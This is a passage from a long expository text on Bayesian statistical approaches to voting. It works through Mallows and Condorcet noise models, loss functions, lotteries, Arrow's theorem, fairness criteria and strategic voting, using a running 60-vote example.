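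Even when a rule fits the framework, its results do not reveal its prior, because the calculation multiplies each prior probability by a loss. Suppose a rule allows a right to be violated only when the lead is at least 18 votes. Prior odds of 1,000 to 1 and equal losses for both kinds of mistake could produce this rule. An even prior would produce the same winners if wrongly violating the right carried 1,000 times the loss of wrongly respecting it.

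## Turning the posterior into a decision

A posterior assigns a probability to each ranking, but it doesn't determine a winner by itself. In the 60-vote election, with φ = 0.9 and equal priors, the probabilities are 44 per cent for bca, 29 per cent for abc, 15 per cent for bac and 12 per cent for the other three rankings combined. The group still has to decide whether it wants a full ranking or just one policy, and which mistakes it would most regret.

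Azari Soufiani, Parkes and Xia (2014), in *A Statistical Decision-Theoretic Framework for Social Choice*, build these choices into the definition of a voting rule. The group first picks a vote model and a prior. It then lists the decisions open to it and adopts a loss function, L(θ, d), where d is the decision and θ the truth. The expected loss of a decision is

R(d) = Σ L(θ, d) · p(θ | V), summed over θ

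and the rule, which they call a Bayesian estimator, picks the decision for which this is lowest.

The simplest loss function assigns a loss of 0 to the true ranking and 1 to every other ranking. The expected loss of a ranking is then one minus its posterior probability, so the group picks the most probable ranking. If all rankings have equal prior probability, this is also the maximum likelihood ranking, so the Kemeny rule is a special case of the framework.

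The decision doesn't have to be a ranking, even when the truth is one. A group that needs only a winner can set the loss to 0 if the alternative it picks is at the top of the true ranking and 1 if it isn't. Azari Soufiani and colleagues also let the group name several joint winners, with a loss equal to the average of their individual losses. Adding an alternative that is less likely to be best raises the expected loss, so the rule can declare a tie only between alternatives that are equally likely to be best.

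### The likeliest ranking and the likeliest winner

The most probable ranking may not begin with the alternative that is most probably best. Take Condorcet's 81 votes on Peter, Paul and Jack, in which Peter beat Paul by a single vote and Paul beat Jack by 69 to 12. Under the Mallows model with φ = 0.95, the posterior is:

| Ranking | Disagreements with the votes | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Peter, Paul, Jack | 73 | 46.6% |
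| Paul, Peter, Jack | 74 | 44.3% |
| Paul, Jack, Peter | 113 | 6.0% |
| Peter, Jack, Paul | 130 | 2.5% |
| Jack first, in either order | 169 or 170 | 0.7% |

The most likely ranking puts Peter first, but Paul is slightly more likely to be the best candidate. The two rankings that begin with Paul have a combined probability of 50.2 per cent, compared with 49.1 per cent for the two that begin with Peter. Paul is ahead because he beat Jack by a larger margin than Peter did, which makes "Paul, Jack, Peter" less unlikely than "Peter, Jack, Paul".

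So, despite Condorcet's objection, a group with very noisy voters should use votes about Jack to help choose between Peter and Paul. Cases like this are behind Young's correction of Condorcet, and they mean that a Bayesian estimator can choose someone other than the Condorcet winner.

Paul overtakes Peter only when the noise is extreme, though. φ has to be above about 0.94, which means voters judge a pair correctly less than 51.5 per cent of the time. These ballots look much less noisy. The Mallows model fits them best with φ at about 0.5, which gives Peter a two-thirds chance of being best. Condorcet was probably right about Peter, even if his general objection was too strong.

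### How sure to be about the 60 votes

In the 60-vote election, b is the likeliest winner at every level of noise, because bca is always the likeliest ranking and bac adds to b's total. The group's confidence in b is another matter:

| φ | Chance that a voter judges a pair correctly | b is best | a is best | c is best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 67% | 94% | 6% | under 1% |
| 0.67 | 60% | 84% | 16% | under 1% |
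| 0.77 | 56% | 74% | 25% | 1% |
| 0.9 | 53% | 59% | 31% | 10% |

With the same ballots, b can be nearly certain or only slightly more likely than not, depending on the analyst's choice of φ, which nobody voted on. The group could estimate φ from the votes, and the best fit is the 0.77 in the table. But the Mallows model fits these ballots so poorly that the resulting 74 per cent deserves little trust.

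This uncertainty can change the winner only if some mistakes do more harm than others. Suppose that wrongly adopting longer prison sentences does three times as much harm as wrongly adopting either of the other policies, because nobody can give the lost years back. With φ = 0.9, the expected loss is 3 × 0.41 = 1.23 for longer sentences (b), 0.69 for more police (a) and 0.90 for c, so the group should hire more police. With φ = 2/3, the expected loss is 0.49 for b and 0.84 for a, so the group should choose longer sentences.

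### When some errors in a ranking are worse than others

A group that must publish a full ranking rarely wants to treat all wrong rankings alike. Gordon and Truchon (2007), in *Social Choice, Optimal Inference and Figure Skating*, point out that the all-or-nothing loss penalizes swapping the last two of ten competitors as heavily as reversing the whole order. Counting the pairs that are in the wrong order is better, but it still treats a mistake about the gold medal like a mistake about ninth place.

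Their own loss function takes each competitor in turn and counts how many rivals the published ranking wrongly places above her. It then weights that count by her true position and adds up the results:

loss = Σ (number wrongly placed above s)^η × (m − true rank of s + 1)^θ, summed over competitors s

Here m is the number of competitors, η controls how fast the penalty grows with the size of an error, and θ controls how much more the top places matter. Gordon and Truchon prefer to set both η and θ to 1. With four competitors, the penalty for swapping the top two is then 20 per cent of the penalty for reversing the whole ranking, and the penalty for swapping the bottom two is 10 per cent.

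This loss function changes the ranking of the three crime policies. With φ = 0.9, the expected loss is 2.64 for bca, the most probable ranking, and 2.58 for bac. The two rankings differ only in the order of a and c. The probability that c is better than a is 54 per cent, but when a is better, it is usually the best of the three, and ranking the best policy low incurs a large loss. So the group should publish bac, which is also the Borda ranking. Below a φ of about 0.88, the evidence for c over a is strong enough that the group should publish bca instead.

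### A truth that may itself be circular

All of this assumes that the true answer is a ranking. Azari Soufiani and colleagues also study a version of Condorcet's model in which each pair of alternatives has a correct order, but these orders need not form a ranking. For example, a may be better than b, b better than c, and c better than a. With three alternatives there are eight possible truths, six of them rankings and two of them cycles.

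The probability that x is the best alternative has a simple formula in this model:

P(x is best) = the product, over every rival y, of 1 / (1 + φ^w(x, y))

where w(x, y) is the number of voters who prefer x to y minus the number who prefer y to x. In the 60 votes, a leads b by 6, b leads c by 24, and c leads a by 10. With φ = 0.9:

| Alternative | Calculation | Probability of being best |
|---|---|---|
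| a | 1/(1 + 0.9⁶) × 1/(1 + 0.9⁻¹⁰) | 17% |
| b | 1/(1 + 0.9⁻⁶) × 1/(1 + 0.9²⁴) | 32% |
| c | 1/(1 + 0.9¹⁰) × 1/(1 + 0.9⁻²⁴) | 5% |

The remaining 46 per cent or so is on the two circles, in which no alternative is best, and nearly all of it is on the circle that matches the majorities. The estimator still picks b because it has the lowest expected loss, but the probability that this choice is wrong is about two in three.

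Under Condorcet's model, less noise lowers the probability that b is best. With φ = 2/3, that probability falls to 8 per cent, and the probability that there is no best alternative rises to 90 per cent. The Mallows model gave b 84 per cent at the same φ. The models differ because a circular majority can only be the result of noise under the Mallows model, whereas Condorcet's allows the true pairwise comparisons to be circular.

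The right model depends on the question. The voters in Young's story compare options by crime prevented per dollar. Since this is a number, the true comparisons can't form a cycle in which A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A. Their model should therefore rule out cycles. A team choosing among three tactics, each of which beats one of the others, should use a model that allows them.

### What the calculation costs

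Three alternatives have six rankings, so a reader can check the Mallows figures by hand. Ten alternatives have 3,628,800 rankings, and 24 have about 6 × 10²³. Azari Soufiani and colleagues prove that no efficient method works in every case unless all NP problems can be solved efficiently, which computer scientists believe is false. Even checking whether a given alternative is the most likely winner under the Mallows model is NP-hard.

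The hardness proof uses the Kemeny rule. If φ is small enough, the single ranking closest to the votes has more probability than all the others combined, so finding the most likely winner means finding the Kemeny winner, a problem already known to be hard. The problem is also hard for larger φ, because copying every ballot t times has the same effect as replacing φ with φᵗ, which is small enough when t is large.

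Condorcet's model avoids the problem because it doesn't require the pairwise comparisons to form a consistent ranking. The formula for each alternative's probability has one factor per rival, so with ten alternatives each probability is a product of nine factors. Computation time therefore grows only polynomially with the number of alternatives.

If the votes come from a Mallows model and the electorate is large, the model that is faster to compute can stand in for the slower one. Azari Soufiani and colleagues prove that the probability that both models' estimators and the Kemeny rule pick the same winner approaches 1 as the number of voters grows. In 10,000 simulated elections with 100 voters and five alternatives, a close approximation to the faster estimator agreed with the Kemeny rule every time. But when they generated votes from a ground truth containing cycles, the two disagreed in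 about 30 per cent of elections with φ at 0.1 or 0.5, and about 10 per cent with φ at 0.9.

### Judging the figure skaters

Gordon and Truchon applied the whole procedure to the judges' rankings from 12 figure-skating competitions at the 1994 and 2002 Winter Olympics. Each competition had 17 to 28 competitors, and officials combined the rankings by a fixed rule.

Their vote model allows for judges ordering two skaters more accurately when the skaters are far apart in the true ranking, and for bias towards skaters from the judge's own country. They estimated both effects and the ranking from the votes. The estimated national bias was positive in all 12 competitions. In the 1994 pairs' long programme, a neutral judge had about a 75 per cent chance of correctly ordering two adjacent pairs in the true ranking, while a judge from the lower-ranked pair's country had about a 65 per cent chance.

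Even 17 competitors can be ranked in more than 350 trillion ways, so Gordon and Truchon used Markov chain Monte Carlo, which samples from a posterior without calculating all of it. The computer starts with some ranking and values for noise and bias. It redraws each skater's position in turn, according to the posterior probabilities with everything else held fixed, then redraws the noise and bias in the same way and repeats the cycle. In the long run, it visits each ranking in proportion to its posterior probability. Gordon and Truchon ran 6,000 cycles and discarded the first 1,000.

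The resulting rankings agreed with the official ones on the top three in every competition but differed lower down. Some of the differences are hard to believe. In the men's short programme in 2002, a skater who placed twelfth out of 28 under the official rule came last under the method.

The search was the weak point, because Gordon and Truchon looked for the lowest expected loss only among the rankings that their chain had visited. In half of the competitions, at least one of four fixed rules (two official ones, Kemeny and Borda) produced a ranking with a lower expected loss than their supposed optimum, by up to 8.4 per cent. In other competitions the fixed rules did far worse, and the Kemeny ranking's expected loss was once more than double that of their choice. They concluded that their method was not yet a serious competitor for the rules in use. Even on 2007 computers, adding the fixed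 rules' rankings to the search would have taken almost no extra computation, and none of those rules could then have beaten the chosen ranking.

### Drawing the decision at random

Besides taking the most probable option or minimising some other loss, Millidge suggests drawing the decision at random, either from the whole posterior (Thompson sampling) or from only the few most probable options (truncated sampling).

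For a single decision with a fixed loss function, drawing an option at random can't reduce the expected loss. A lottery's expected loss is an average of its options' expected losses, so it is never below the lowest of them. In the 60-vote election with φ = 0.9, choosing b gives a 59 per cent chance of picking the best policy, compared with 45 per cent for drawing from the whole posterior and 49 per cent for drawing from the top two.

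Random draws make more sense when a group decides repeatedly and learns from the results. A city that always chose b might never discover that a works better. But random draws sometimes select improbable options. If the posterior odds against violating a right are 1,000 to 1 on each draw, 1,000 independent draws have about a 63 per cent chance of producing at least one violation. Truncated sampling prevents this as long as the option that violates the right stays off the shortlist.

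Millidge also wonders why no political system decides by a lottery weighted by vote share. A bill with 51 votes for and 49 against would have a 51 per cent chance of passing, and a party with a tenth of the seats would get its way a tenth of the time. He recognises that people could keep reintroducing an unpopular bill until it passed by chance, and suggests limiting how many bills each party can propose. With 10 per cent support, a bill would have a better than even chance of passing within seven attempts.

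This lottery by vote share differs from sampling from the posterior. If each voter is right 60 per cent of the time and the priors are equal, a 51–49 vote gives odds of 1.5² to 1 in favour of the bill, so a draw from the posterior would pass it 69 per cent of the time. If the vote is 5,100 to 4,900, a draw from the posterior would almost certainly pass the bill, while the lottery would still pass it only 51 per cent of the time.

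Posterior probability and vote share can rank elections in opposite orders. *On the significance of the absolute margin* compares a jury of 12 that votes unanimously to convict with a jury of 1,000 that splits 507 to 493. If each juror is right 60 per cent of the time and the priors are equal, the probability of guilt is 99.2 per cent in the first case and 99.7 per cent in the second, because a lead of 14 is stronger evidence than a lead of 12. A lottery by vote share would convict the first defendant with certainty and the second about half the time.

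The difference comes from the two kinds of spread in Millidge's framework. A draw from the posterior reflects the group's uncertainty about the answer, which shrinks as votes come in. A lottery by vote share reflects the division among voters, and more votes only make the estimate of that division more precise. The lottery is a reasonable way to share power among people who want different things, but it makes odd use of a jury's evidence.

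### Maximal lotteries

Vote shares count only first choices. The maximal lottery, which Germain Kreweras proposed in 1965, also randomises but uses all the head-to-head results. Its probabilities are set so that no alternative beats the lottery on average. If there is a Condorcet winner, the lottery always picks it, so the majority's choice always wins a 51–49 vote between two options.

The choice is random only when the majorities form a cycle. With three alternatives, each one's probability is then proportional to the winning margin between the other two. In the 60 votes those margins are 24 for b over c, 10 for c over a and 6 for a over b, so a, b and c get probabilities of 24/40, 10/40 and 6/40. We can check this by comparing the lottery with b. The lottery picks a 60 per cent of the time, and a beats b by 6. It picks c 15 per cent of the time, and c loses to b by 24. The lottery's average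 margin over b is therefore 0.6 × 6 − 0.15 × 24 = 0, and its average margins over a and c are also 0.

| Way of drawing from the 60 votes | a | b | c |
|---|---|---|---|
| Posterior, Mallows model with φ = 0.9 | 31% | 59% | 10% |
| Posterior, top two only | 34% | 66% | 0% |
| Share of first choices | 38% | 32% | 30% |
| Maximal lottery | 60% | 25% | 15% |

The maximal lottery favours a, although b is more likely to be the best policy under both error models. The lottery has no error model, so it does not treat the narrow majority for a over b as a probable mistake. If 600 people voted in the same proportions, the posterior probability of b would rise from 59 to more than 98 per cent, but the maximal lottery would not change. Some AI researchers now train language models on a similar principle, using Nash learning from human feedback. Halpern and colleagues describe this method as working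 directly from pairwise preferences instead of first reducing them to a score.

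## Checking the rule against Arrow's theorem and the majority criterion

Pairwise majority voting cannot rank the three policies in the 60-vote election, because each policy loses to one of the others. Other methods avoid this problem but have other faults. In 1951 the economist Kenneth Arrow proved that no method of combining rankings can meet a short list of conditions that each look harmless. A Bayesian estimator that takes rankings as its input is such a method, so it must break at least one of the conditions.

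### What Arrow proved

The theorem concerns methods that turn a profile into a ranking for the group, possibly with ties. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow’s Theorem* (2014) gives the conditions in their modern form:

| Condition | What it requires |
|---|---|
| Unrestricted domain | The method gives a result for every possible profile. |
| Social ordering | The result is always a ranking, never a circle. |
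| Weak Pareto | If every voter puts x above y, so does the group. |
| Non-dictatorship | There is no voter whose strict preferences the group always shares, however the others vote. |
| Independence of irrelevant alternatives | If every voter orders x and y the same way in two profiles, the group orders x and y the same way in both. |

By Arrow's theorem, no method meets all five conditions when there are three or more alternatives and a finite number of voters. With only two alternatives, simple majority rule meets them all.

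Grossi's proof of Arrow's theorem, simplified here, uses sets of voters who can impose their view on the group. A set of voters is decisive if, for any alternatives x and y, the group ranks x above y whenever every member of the set does. Weak Pareto makes the set of all voters decisive. The proof then shows that any decisive set with at least two members contains a smaller decisive set. Repeating this step eventually leaves a single decisive voter, who is a dictator.

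To find the smaller set, split a decisive set into two parts, G and H, and suppose that people vote as follows:

| Voters | Vote |
|---|---|
| G | abc |
| H | bca |
| Everyone else | cab |

These three votes make up Condorcet's circle. G and H both put b above c, so the group does too. Since the result has to be a ranking, the group must then put a above c or b above a (or both). In the first case G prevails on that pair against everybody else, and in the second H does. By independence, whichever part of the set prevailed will prevail on the same pair whenever everybody else opposes it, wherever the voters place the third alternative.

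This power extends to the other pairs. Suppose G can secure a over c against everybody else. Let G vote acb, and let all the others put c first. G secures a over c, and everyone puts c above b, so the collective ranking must put a above b. The others could have ordered a and b either way, so by independence G can always secure a over b. Similar steps for the remaining pairs show that G is decisive.

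### Which condition a Bayesian estimator breaks

A Bayesian estimator can produce a full ranking by ordering the alternatives from lowest to highest expected loss. Under the Mallows model with equal priors, and with a loss of 1 for choosing any alternative that is not truly the best, the estimator gives a ranking for every profile. The ranking cannot contain cycles because it orders the alternatives by a number. If every voter puts x above y, x is more likely than y to be the best, so x ranks higher. All votes count equally, so no voter is a dictator.

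The estimator must therefore violate independence, and it does so on the 60 votes. With φ = 0.9, b has a 59 per cent chance of being best and a has a 31 per cent chance. Suppose every voter moves c to the bottom of her ballot and leaves a and b in the same order. The profile becomes 33 abc and 27 bac, and the probabilities become 65 per cent for a and 35 per cent for b. The group's order of a and b has reversed, although no voter has changed her mind about them. The swing is larger if voters are more reliable. With φ = 0.5, the probability that a is best rises from 6 to 98 per cent.

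Removing c from the ballot also makes a the winner, by 33 to 27. Arrow motivated his condition with a case of this kind, in which a candidate dies after the vote. But his formal condition compares two profiles over the same alternatives, so the example has to move c instead of deleting it.

An uneven prior can also violate weak Pareto. With the earlier prior of 1,000 to 1 against violating a right, a lead of 17 votes is not enough to allow the violation, so the rule would reject something that all members of a group of 17 want. Designers who use a prior to protect rights may welcome this. In 1970 the economist Amartya Sen proved that weak Pareto and an unrestricted domain conflict with giving each person a private sphere in which her preference prevails.

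### When votes about c are evidence about a and b

The Bayesian defence is that independence would force a group to ignore relevant evidence. If the three policies have a true ranking, at least one of the circular majorities must be wrong, and the narrowest, 33 to 27 for a over b, is the most likely to be wrong. When everyone puts c last, there is no circle, so the group no longer has this reason to doubt the majority for a over b.

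Arrow argued that a society can observe preferences only among the alternatives available to it. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy recounts, Gerry Mackie objects that this confuses two kinds of irrelevance. In the 2000 American presidential election, voters' opinions of Abraham Lincoln had no bearing on the choice between George W. Bush and Al Gore. Ralph Nader, unlike Lincoln, was on the ballot, yet Arrow's condition excludes voters' opinions of him too. Iain McLean defends the condition by arguing that voting methods without it invite insincere votes, the subject of the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem.

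The Bayesian defence works only if there is a correct ranking of a and b. Suppose the alternatives are three sites for a park, and everybody wants it close to home. Then 33 people live closer to a, and 27 live closer to b. None of them has made a mistake, so the majority cycle gives no reason to think the majority for a over b is an error.

Votes about *c* may still be evidence of how much people have at stake. Of the 27 who prefer *b* to *a*, 17 put *c* between them, which suggests that *a* is much further from their homes than *b*. None of the 33 who prefer *a* to *b* did so. The Borda count uses this information. Each of the 33 gives *a* one point more than *b*. Ten of the 27 give *b* one point more than *a*, and the other 17 give it two more, so *b* wins by 44 − 33 = 11 points.

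The economist Eric Maskin defended the Borda count along these lines in 2025. He accepts that a voting method should prevent vote-splitting, in which a candidate loses because a similar one takes some of her support. But he argues that Arrow's condition is stronger than necessary for this and makes a method insensitive to how strongly voters feel. His weaker condition lets the group's ranking of x and y depend on how many alternatives each voter places between them. The Borda count is the only method that meets this condition, Arrow's other conditions, the requirements of May's theorem and a mild consistency condition.

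Maskin's argument does not work for Bayesian estimators in general. Suppose the 18 voters who put c first move it to last place, making the profile 33 abc, 17 bca and 10 bac. Nobody has changed the order of a and b or the number of alternatives between them, and b still wins the Borda count by 11 points. But under the Mallows model with φ = 0.9, a now has a 64 per cent chance of being best, and b has 36 per cent. The estimator therefore violates Maskin's condition as well as Arrow's. If the model is right, this is sensible, because moving c has removed the majority cycle.

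Counting the alternatives in between also gives influence to whoever nominates them. Suppose a beats b by 33 to 27 when they are the only sites. The supporters of b then nominate c, a slightly worse site on the same street as b. The ballots become 33 abc and 27 bca, and b wins the Borda count by 87 points to 66. The Mallows estimator still picks a unless φ is above about 0.92, but it also has a problem with near-copies. Anyone who underrates b will probably underrate a site on the same street, and the model treats this one misjudgement as two.

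Arrow's independence condition can exclude relevant information even when a group is not looking for a truth. The economist Marc Fleurbaey gives the example of Ann, who has ten apples and two oranges, and Bob, who has three apples and eleven oranges. Whether either envies the other depends on whether they would prefer the other's basket. Suppose the group is deciding whether to move some fruit from Bob to Ann. Under Arrow's condition, its ranking of the two allocations cannot depend on how Ann and Bob rank the versions with their baskets swapped, so it cannot take envy into account.

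### How a majority's favourite can lose

Under the majority criterion, an alternative that more than half of the voters put first must win. The Condorcet criterion is more demanding, because it requires every Condorcet winner to win, including one with few first places. Azari Soufiani and colleagues prove that Bayesian estimators can fail both. In one version of their example, 11 voters rank three alternatives cbd and nine rank them bdc. Under Condorcet's model, in which the true comparisons may form a circle, φ = 0.9 gives these probabilities:

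| Alternative | Head-to-head results | Probability of being best |
|---|---|---|
| b | Loses to c by 9–11, beats d by 20–0 | 0.45 × 0.89 = 40% |
| c | Beats b by 11–9, beats d by 11–9 | 0.55 × 0.55 = 31% |
| d | Loses to b by 0–20, loses to c by 9–11 | 0.11 × 0.45 = 5% |

The remaining 25 per cent or so is on circles, which have no best alternative. The estimator elects b, although 11 of the 20 voters put c first.

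Alternative c is best only if it is truly better than both b and d, and with voters this noisy, an 11–9 majority is only slightly better evidence than a coin toss. Alternative b is almost certainly better than d, so b is almost certainly best if the narrow majority for c over b is wrong. Under the Mallows model, b also wins, with a 53 per cent probability of being best, against 41 per cent for c.

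In both models, c wins if φ is below about 0.79, meaning that voters judge a pair correctly at least 56 per cent of the time. These voters seem more accurate than that. All 20 put b above d, and under the Mallows model with φ = 0.9 the chance of such agreement is less than one in 100,000, even if b is truly better. The Mallows model fits the ballots best when φ is about 0.5, which gives c a 76 per cent chance of being best. A group that estimated φ from its own ballots would therefore choose c, as the majority criterion requires.

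More alternatives make the problem worse. Suppose the 11 voters put c first and b second, the nine put b first and c last, and everyone ranks the other alternatives in the same order. With φ = 0.5, each extra alternative multiplies c's probability of being best under Condorcet's model by 0.8 but hardly affects b's. With nine alternatives, b's probability is 20 per cent and c's is 17 per cent. Azari Soufiani and colleagues prove that under this model the majority's favourite can lose at every level of noise.

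If the 11 voters simply want c, there is no uncertainty about whether c is "really" better than b, so this argument for b no longer applies. Someone could still defend b as a compromise, because nobody puts it last and nine people put c last. The group would then be weighing the interests of the nine against those of the 11, which is a question of fairness.

### Two electorates that agree and then disagree

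Azari Soufiani and colleagues also show that their estimators fail consistency, which requires that if two groups share any winners, exactly those win when the groups vote together. Conitzer and Sandholm's lemma about merging votes does not rule this out, because it applies to single outcomes, whereas "c is best" in these models covers every possible truth with c at the top. Two groups can both support "c is best" while favoring different truths.

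Suppose there are four alternatives, b, c, d and e, and two groups of voters. In both groups, b ties with c, d ties with e, and c beats d and e by ten votes each. In the first group, b beats d by 20 votes and ties with e. In the second, b beats e by 20 and ties with d. With φ = 0.9, Condorcet's model gives c a 27 per cent chance of being best in each group and b only a 22 per cent chance, because b's tie with d or e gives it only an even chance of being better than that alternative. When the groups vote together, b and c both beat d and e by 20, so they tie for the win.

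### Which fairness criteria an estimator can meet

Xia studied these criteria for Bayesian estimators in general. When votes are drawn independently from the same model, an estimator always treats voters alike. The four families Xia examined are also monotonic, so ranking a winner higher on some ballots never makes it lose.

Whether an estimator meets the Condorcet criterion depends on φ and the number of alternatives, m. In the model in the last row of this table, the hidden quantity is only the pair of alternatives with the clearest difference between them:

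| Vote model | Loss | Condition for always electing a Condorcet winner | Largest φ, m = 3 | Largest φ, m = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mallows | 1 if the choice is not the best | φ + φ² + … + φ^(m−1) ≤ 1 | 0.62 | 0.50 |
| Condorcet's | Number of alternatives better than the choice | φ ≤ 1/(m − 1) | 0.50 | 0.11 |
| Clearest pair | 1 if the choice is the worse of the pair | φ ≤ 1/(m − 1) | 0.50 | 0.11 |

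The condition for the Mallows model comes from a worst case in which a beats every rival by one vote, while b beats everything except a by a huge margin. The likeliest ranking puts a first and b second. Moving a down one place adds one disagreement with the votes, so the new ranking is φ times as probable as the original. Moving a down two places makes it φ² times as probable, and so on. All these new rankings have b on top. If their probabilities add up to more than that of the original ranking, b wins.

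The loss function matters too. If the group in the clearest-pair model counts any choice other than the better of the two as a loss, the estimator fails the Condorcet criterion for some profiles at every φ.

No Bayesian estimator can meet the strict Condorcet criterion, which says that if some alternatives win or tie every head-to-head vote, exactly those alternatives must win. Xia proves that an estimator could meet this criterion only if any two alternatives that tied head to head always had equal expected losses. If two voters rank the alternatives acb and bac, then a ties with b and b ties with c, so all three would have the same expected loss and c would be a joint winner. But c loses to a by two votes to none, so the criterion excludes it.

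A group might give up the strict criterion fairly easily, since exact ties are rare in large electorates. The thresholds in the table are a bigger concern. With ten alternatives, Condorcet's model with the loss in the table is sure to elect a Condorcet winner only if voters judge each pair correctly at least 90 per cent of the time.

### Votes that contain more than a ranking

Arrow's theorem assumes that voters supply only rankings. In *Preference Aggregation as Bayesian Inference*, each vote is a set of numbers that add up to one, so the theorem does not apply directly. Averaging these numbers satisfies all five of Arrow's conditions, restated for votes of this kind: it works for every profile, always produces a ranking, follows any unanimous preference, has no dictator, and orders a and b using only the numbers that voters gave to a and b.

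The price is a comparison between people. Suppose that Ann would get 80 units of welfare from a and 20 from b, while Bob would get 1 from a and 9 from b. The group could add up their welfare in several ways:

| Method | Total for a | Total for b | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original units | 80 + 1 = 81 | 20 + 9 = 29 | a |
| Each person's numbers add up to one | 0.8 + 0.1 = 0.9 | 0.2 + 0.9 = 1.1 | b |
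| Each person's numbers run from 0 to 1 | 1 + 0 = 1 | 0 + 1 = 1 | Tie |

The method in the last row is relative utilitarianism, which *Bayesian social aggregation* (2024) describes as rescaling each person's utilities to run from 0 to 1 and then adding them up. Both kinds of rescaling discard the information that Ann has far more at stake than Bob.

This matters less if the numbers represent beliefs. If Ann's 0.8 is her probability that a is the better option, the laws of probability require her numbers to add up to one, and her 0.8 means the same as Bob's would, provided both judge their own uncertainty well. If the numbers represent what people want, making them add up to one amounts to assuming that everyone has the same amount at stake. Millidge's description of his votes fits either reading.

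Arrow restricted votes to rankings because he thought it made no sense to add one person's utility to another's. Sen showed in 1970 that using numerical utilities does not avoid the impossibility unless they are comparable between people. If nothing fixes how Bob's units compare with Ann's, multiplying all of Bob's numbers by ten should not affect the group's choice. But in the example, this changes the totals to 90 for a and 110 for b. Harsanyi's theorem supports adding up utilities, but does not determine how one person's units compare with another's.

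A group that accepts such comparisons can use the original units and choose a, which has the higher total. Or it can follow Rawls and choose b, because Bob gets only 1 unit from a.

Making each person's numbers add up to one cancels any change in her units, but it again lets other options affect the choice between two alternatives. Suppose that a is worth 3 to Ann and b is worth 1, while for Bob a is worth 1 and b is worth 2. After rescaling, a wins by 1.08 to 0.92. Now add an option c, which is worth 6 to Ann and nothing to Bob. Ann's numbers become 0.3 for a, 0.1 for b and 0.6 for c, while Bob's do not change. The totals are now 0.63 for a, 0.77 for b and 0.60 for c, so b wins. Adding c changed the winner even though c came last and a and b are worth the same to Ann and Bob as before. Averaging such votes meets Arrow's independence condition only if we treat the rescaled numbers, rather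 than the welfare behind them, as people's preferences.

Grades such as "good", "acceptable" and "poor" are a less demanding input. If an odd number of voters grade each alternative and the group ranks the alternatives by their median grades, all five conditions hold in a form adapted to grades. Michel Balinski and Rida Laraki developed this into a voting method called majority judgment. However, voters need to mean roughly the same thing by each grade. If their standards can differ widely, grades contain no more information than rankings, and a theorem closely related to Arrow's applies. Raj found that people use a rating scale in different ways, which suggests that this is a practical problem. Arrow acknowledged in a 2012 interview that his theorem does not cover voting by grades.

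### Electorates with similar ways of thinking

A group can also avoid Arrow's result if some profiles never occur. Suppose that the alternatives lie along a line, from low to high spending for example, and that each voter likes them less the further they are from her favourite. Such preferences are called single-peaked. Duncan Black proved in 1948 that with an odd number of voters, head-to-head majorities then always form a ranking. The winner is the median voter's favourite, which is the middle one when all the voters' favourites are listed in order along the line.

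The 60 votes are not single-peaked. With three alternatives and no ties, preferences are single-peaked only if nobody ranks the alternative in the middle of the line last, but here each policy is last on some ballots. If the ten cab voters switched to cba, nobody would rank b last, and b would beat a by 37 to 23 and c by 42 to 18. Deliberation may cause such changes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites evidence from Christian List and colleagues that discussion sometimes moves a group towards single-peaked preferences, even when members still disagree about which option is best.

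Single-peaked preferences make majority rule consistent, but a Bayesian estimator can still choose a different winner. The 20 votes in the majority example are single-peaked on the line c, b, d, and c is the median favourite, but both estimators elect b when φ = 0.9.

### What randomising achieves

Arrow's theorem concerns methods that always return the same ranking for the same votes, so it does not cover lotteries. Millidge's proposal to choose policies in proportion to their votes amounts to drawing one ballot at random and adopting its first choice. If the group adopts the whole ranking on that ballot instead, the chance that it puts a above b is 33 in 60, wherever the voters place c. The result is always a ranking, and it respects any unanimous preference. No voter is certain to get her way before the draw, but the voter whose ballot is drawn determines the group's whole ranking.

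The maximal lottery has no dictator, but its choice between a and b depends on where voters rank c. For the 60 votes, it gives b a 25 per cent chance of winning. If every voter moves c to last place, a becomes the Condorcet winner and wins with certainty.

Xia proves that, for finding the best alternative under the Mallows model, no method, randomised or not, has a lower worst-case expected loss across all possible true rankings than the Mallows estimator. With φ = 0.9 in the 20-vote example, this estimator elects b, the maximal lottery elects c, and a random ballot elects c 55 per cent of the time and b 45 per cent.

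## Checking the rule against strategic voting

All the vote models so far assume that people vote sincerely, even if they make mistakes. But a voter who knows the model can work out how each ballot would move the posterior and cast the one that helps her most. As with IMDb's formula, publishing the model makes this easier.

### Manipulating the 60 votes

With honest ballots, the Kemeny rule and the Mallows estimator both elect b, which the ten cab voters like least. These ten can't get c elected, but they can get their second choice, a, by reporting acb. Each false ballot moves one vote from c to a in the contest between those two and changes nothing else:

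| cab voters who report acb | c against a | Comparisons that agree with bca | Comparisons that agree with abc | Kemeny winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 35–25 | 104 | 100 | b |
| 2 | 33–27 | 102 | 102 | Tie between a and b |
| 3 | 32–28 | 101 | 103 | a |
| 10 | 25–35 | 94 | 110 | a |

If only three switch, the two bac voters can make b win again by reporting bca. If all ten switch, a has 33 first places and beats both rivals however the other 27 vote.

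The Mallows estimator is slightly harder to manipulate when there is more noise. Three false ballots are enough to make policy a the most likely to be best when φ = 0.5, but it takes five when φ = 0.9.

The group would have no sign that anything was wrong. With φ = 0.5, b has a 94 per cent chance of being best given the honest ballots, while a has a 98 per cent chance given the set with ten false reports. The Mallows model also fits the set with false reports better. At the best-fitting φ, that set is about 39 times as probable as under random voting, compared with 6 times for the honest ballots.

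The Borda count just survives this attack, with 69 points for b and 68 for a, but fails if two of the abc voters also report acb. According to Grossi, the French Academy of Sciences tried Borda's method and dropped it because it was so easy to manipulate. Borda replied that his scheme was "intended for only honest men".

### The Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem

A rule is strategyproof if no voter can get a result she prefers by misreporting, whatever the others do. Simple majority rule is strategyproof for two alternatives, because a false vote can only help the one she likes less. Gibbard (1973) and Satterthwaite (1975) proved that, for three or more alternatives, dictatorships are the only strategyproof rules that always return a single winner and allow each alternative to win for some set of ballots.

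The result is closely related to Arrow's theorem. In the earlier example with φ = 0.9, b lost to a once every voter had moved c to last place. If the voters make this change one at a time, at some point a single voter's change switches the winner from b to a. If she prefers a, she would gain by casting her new ballot when her old one is honest. If she prefers b, she would gain by casting her old ballot when her new one is honest. A rule that violates Arrow's independence condition in this way therefore gives some voter a reason to misreport in some election.

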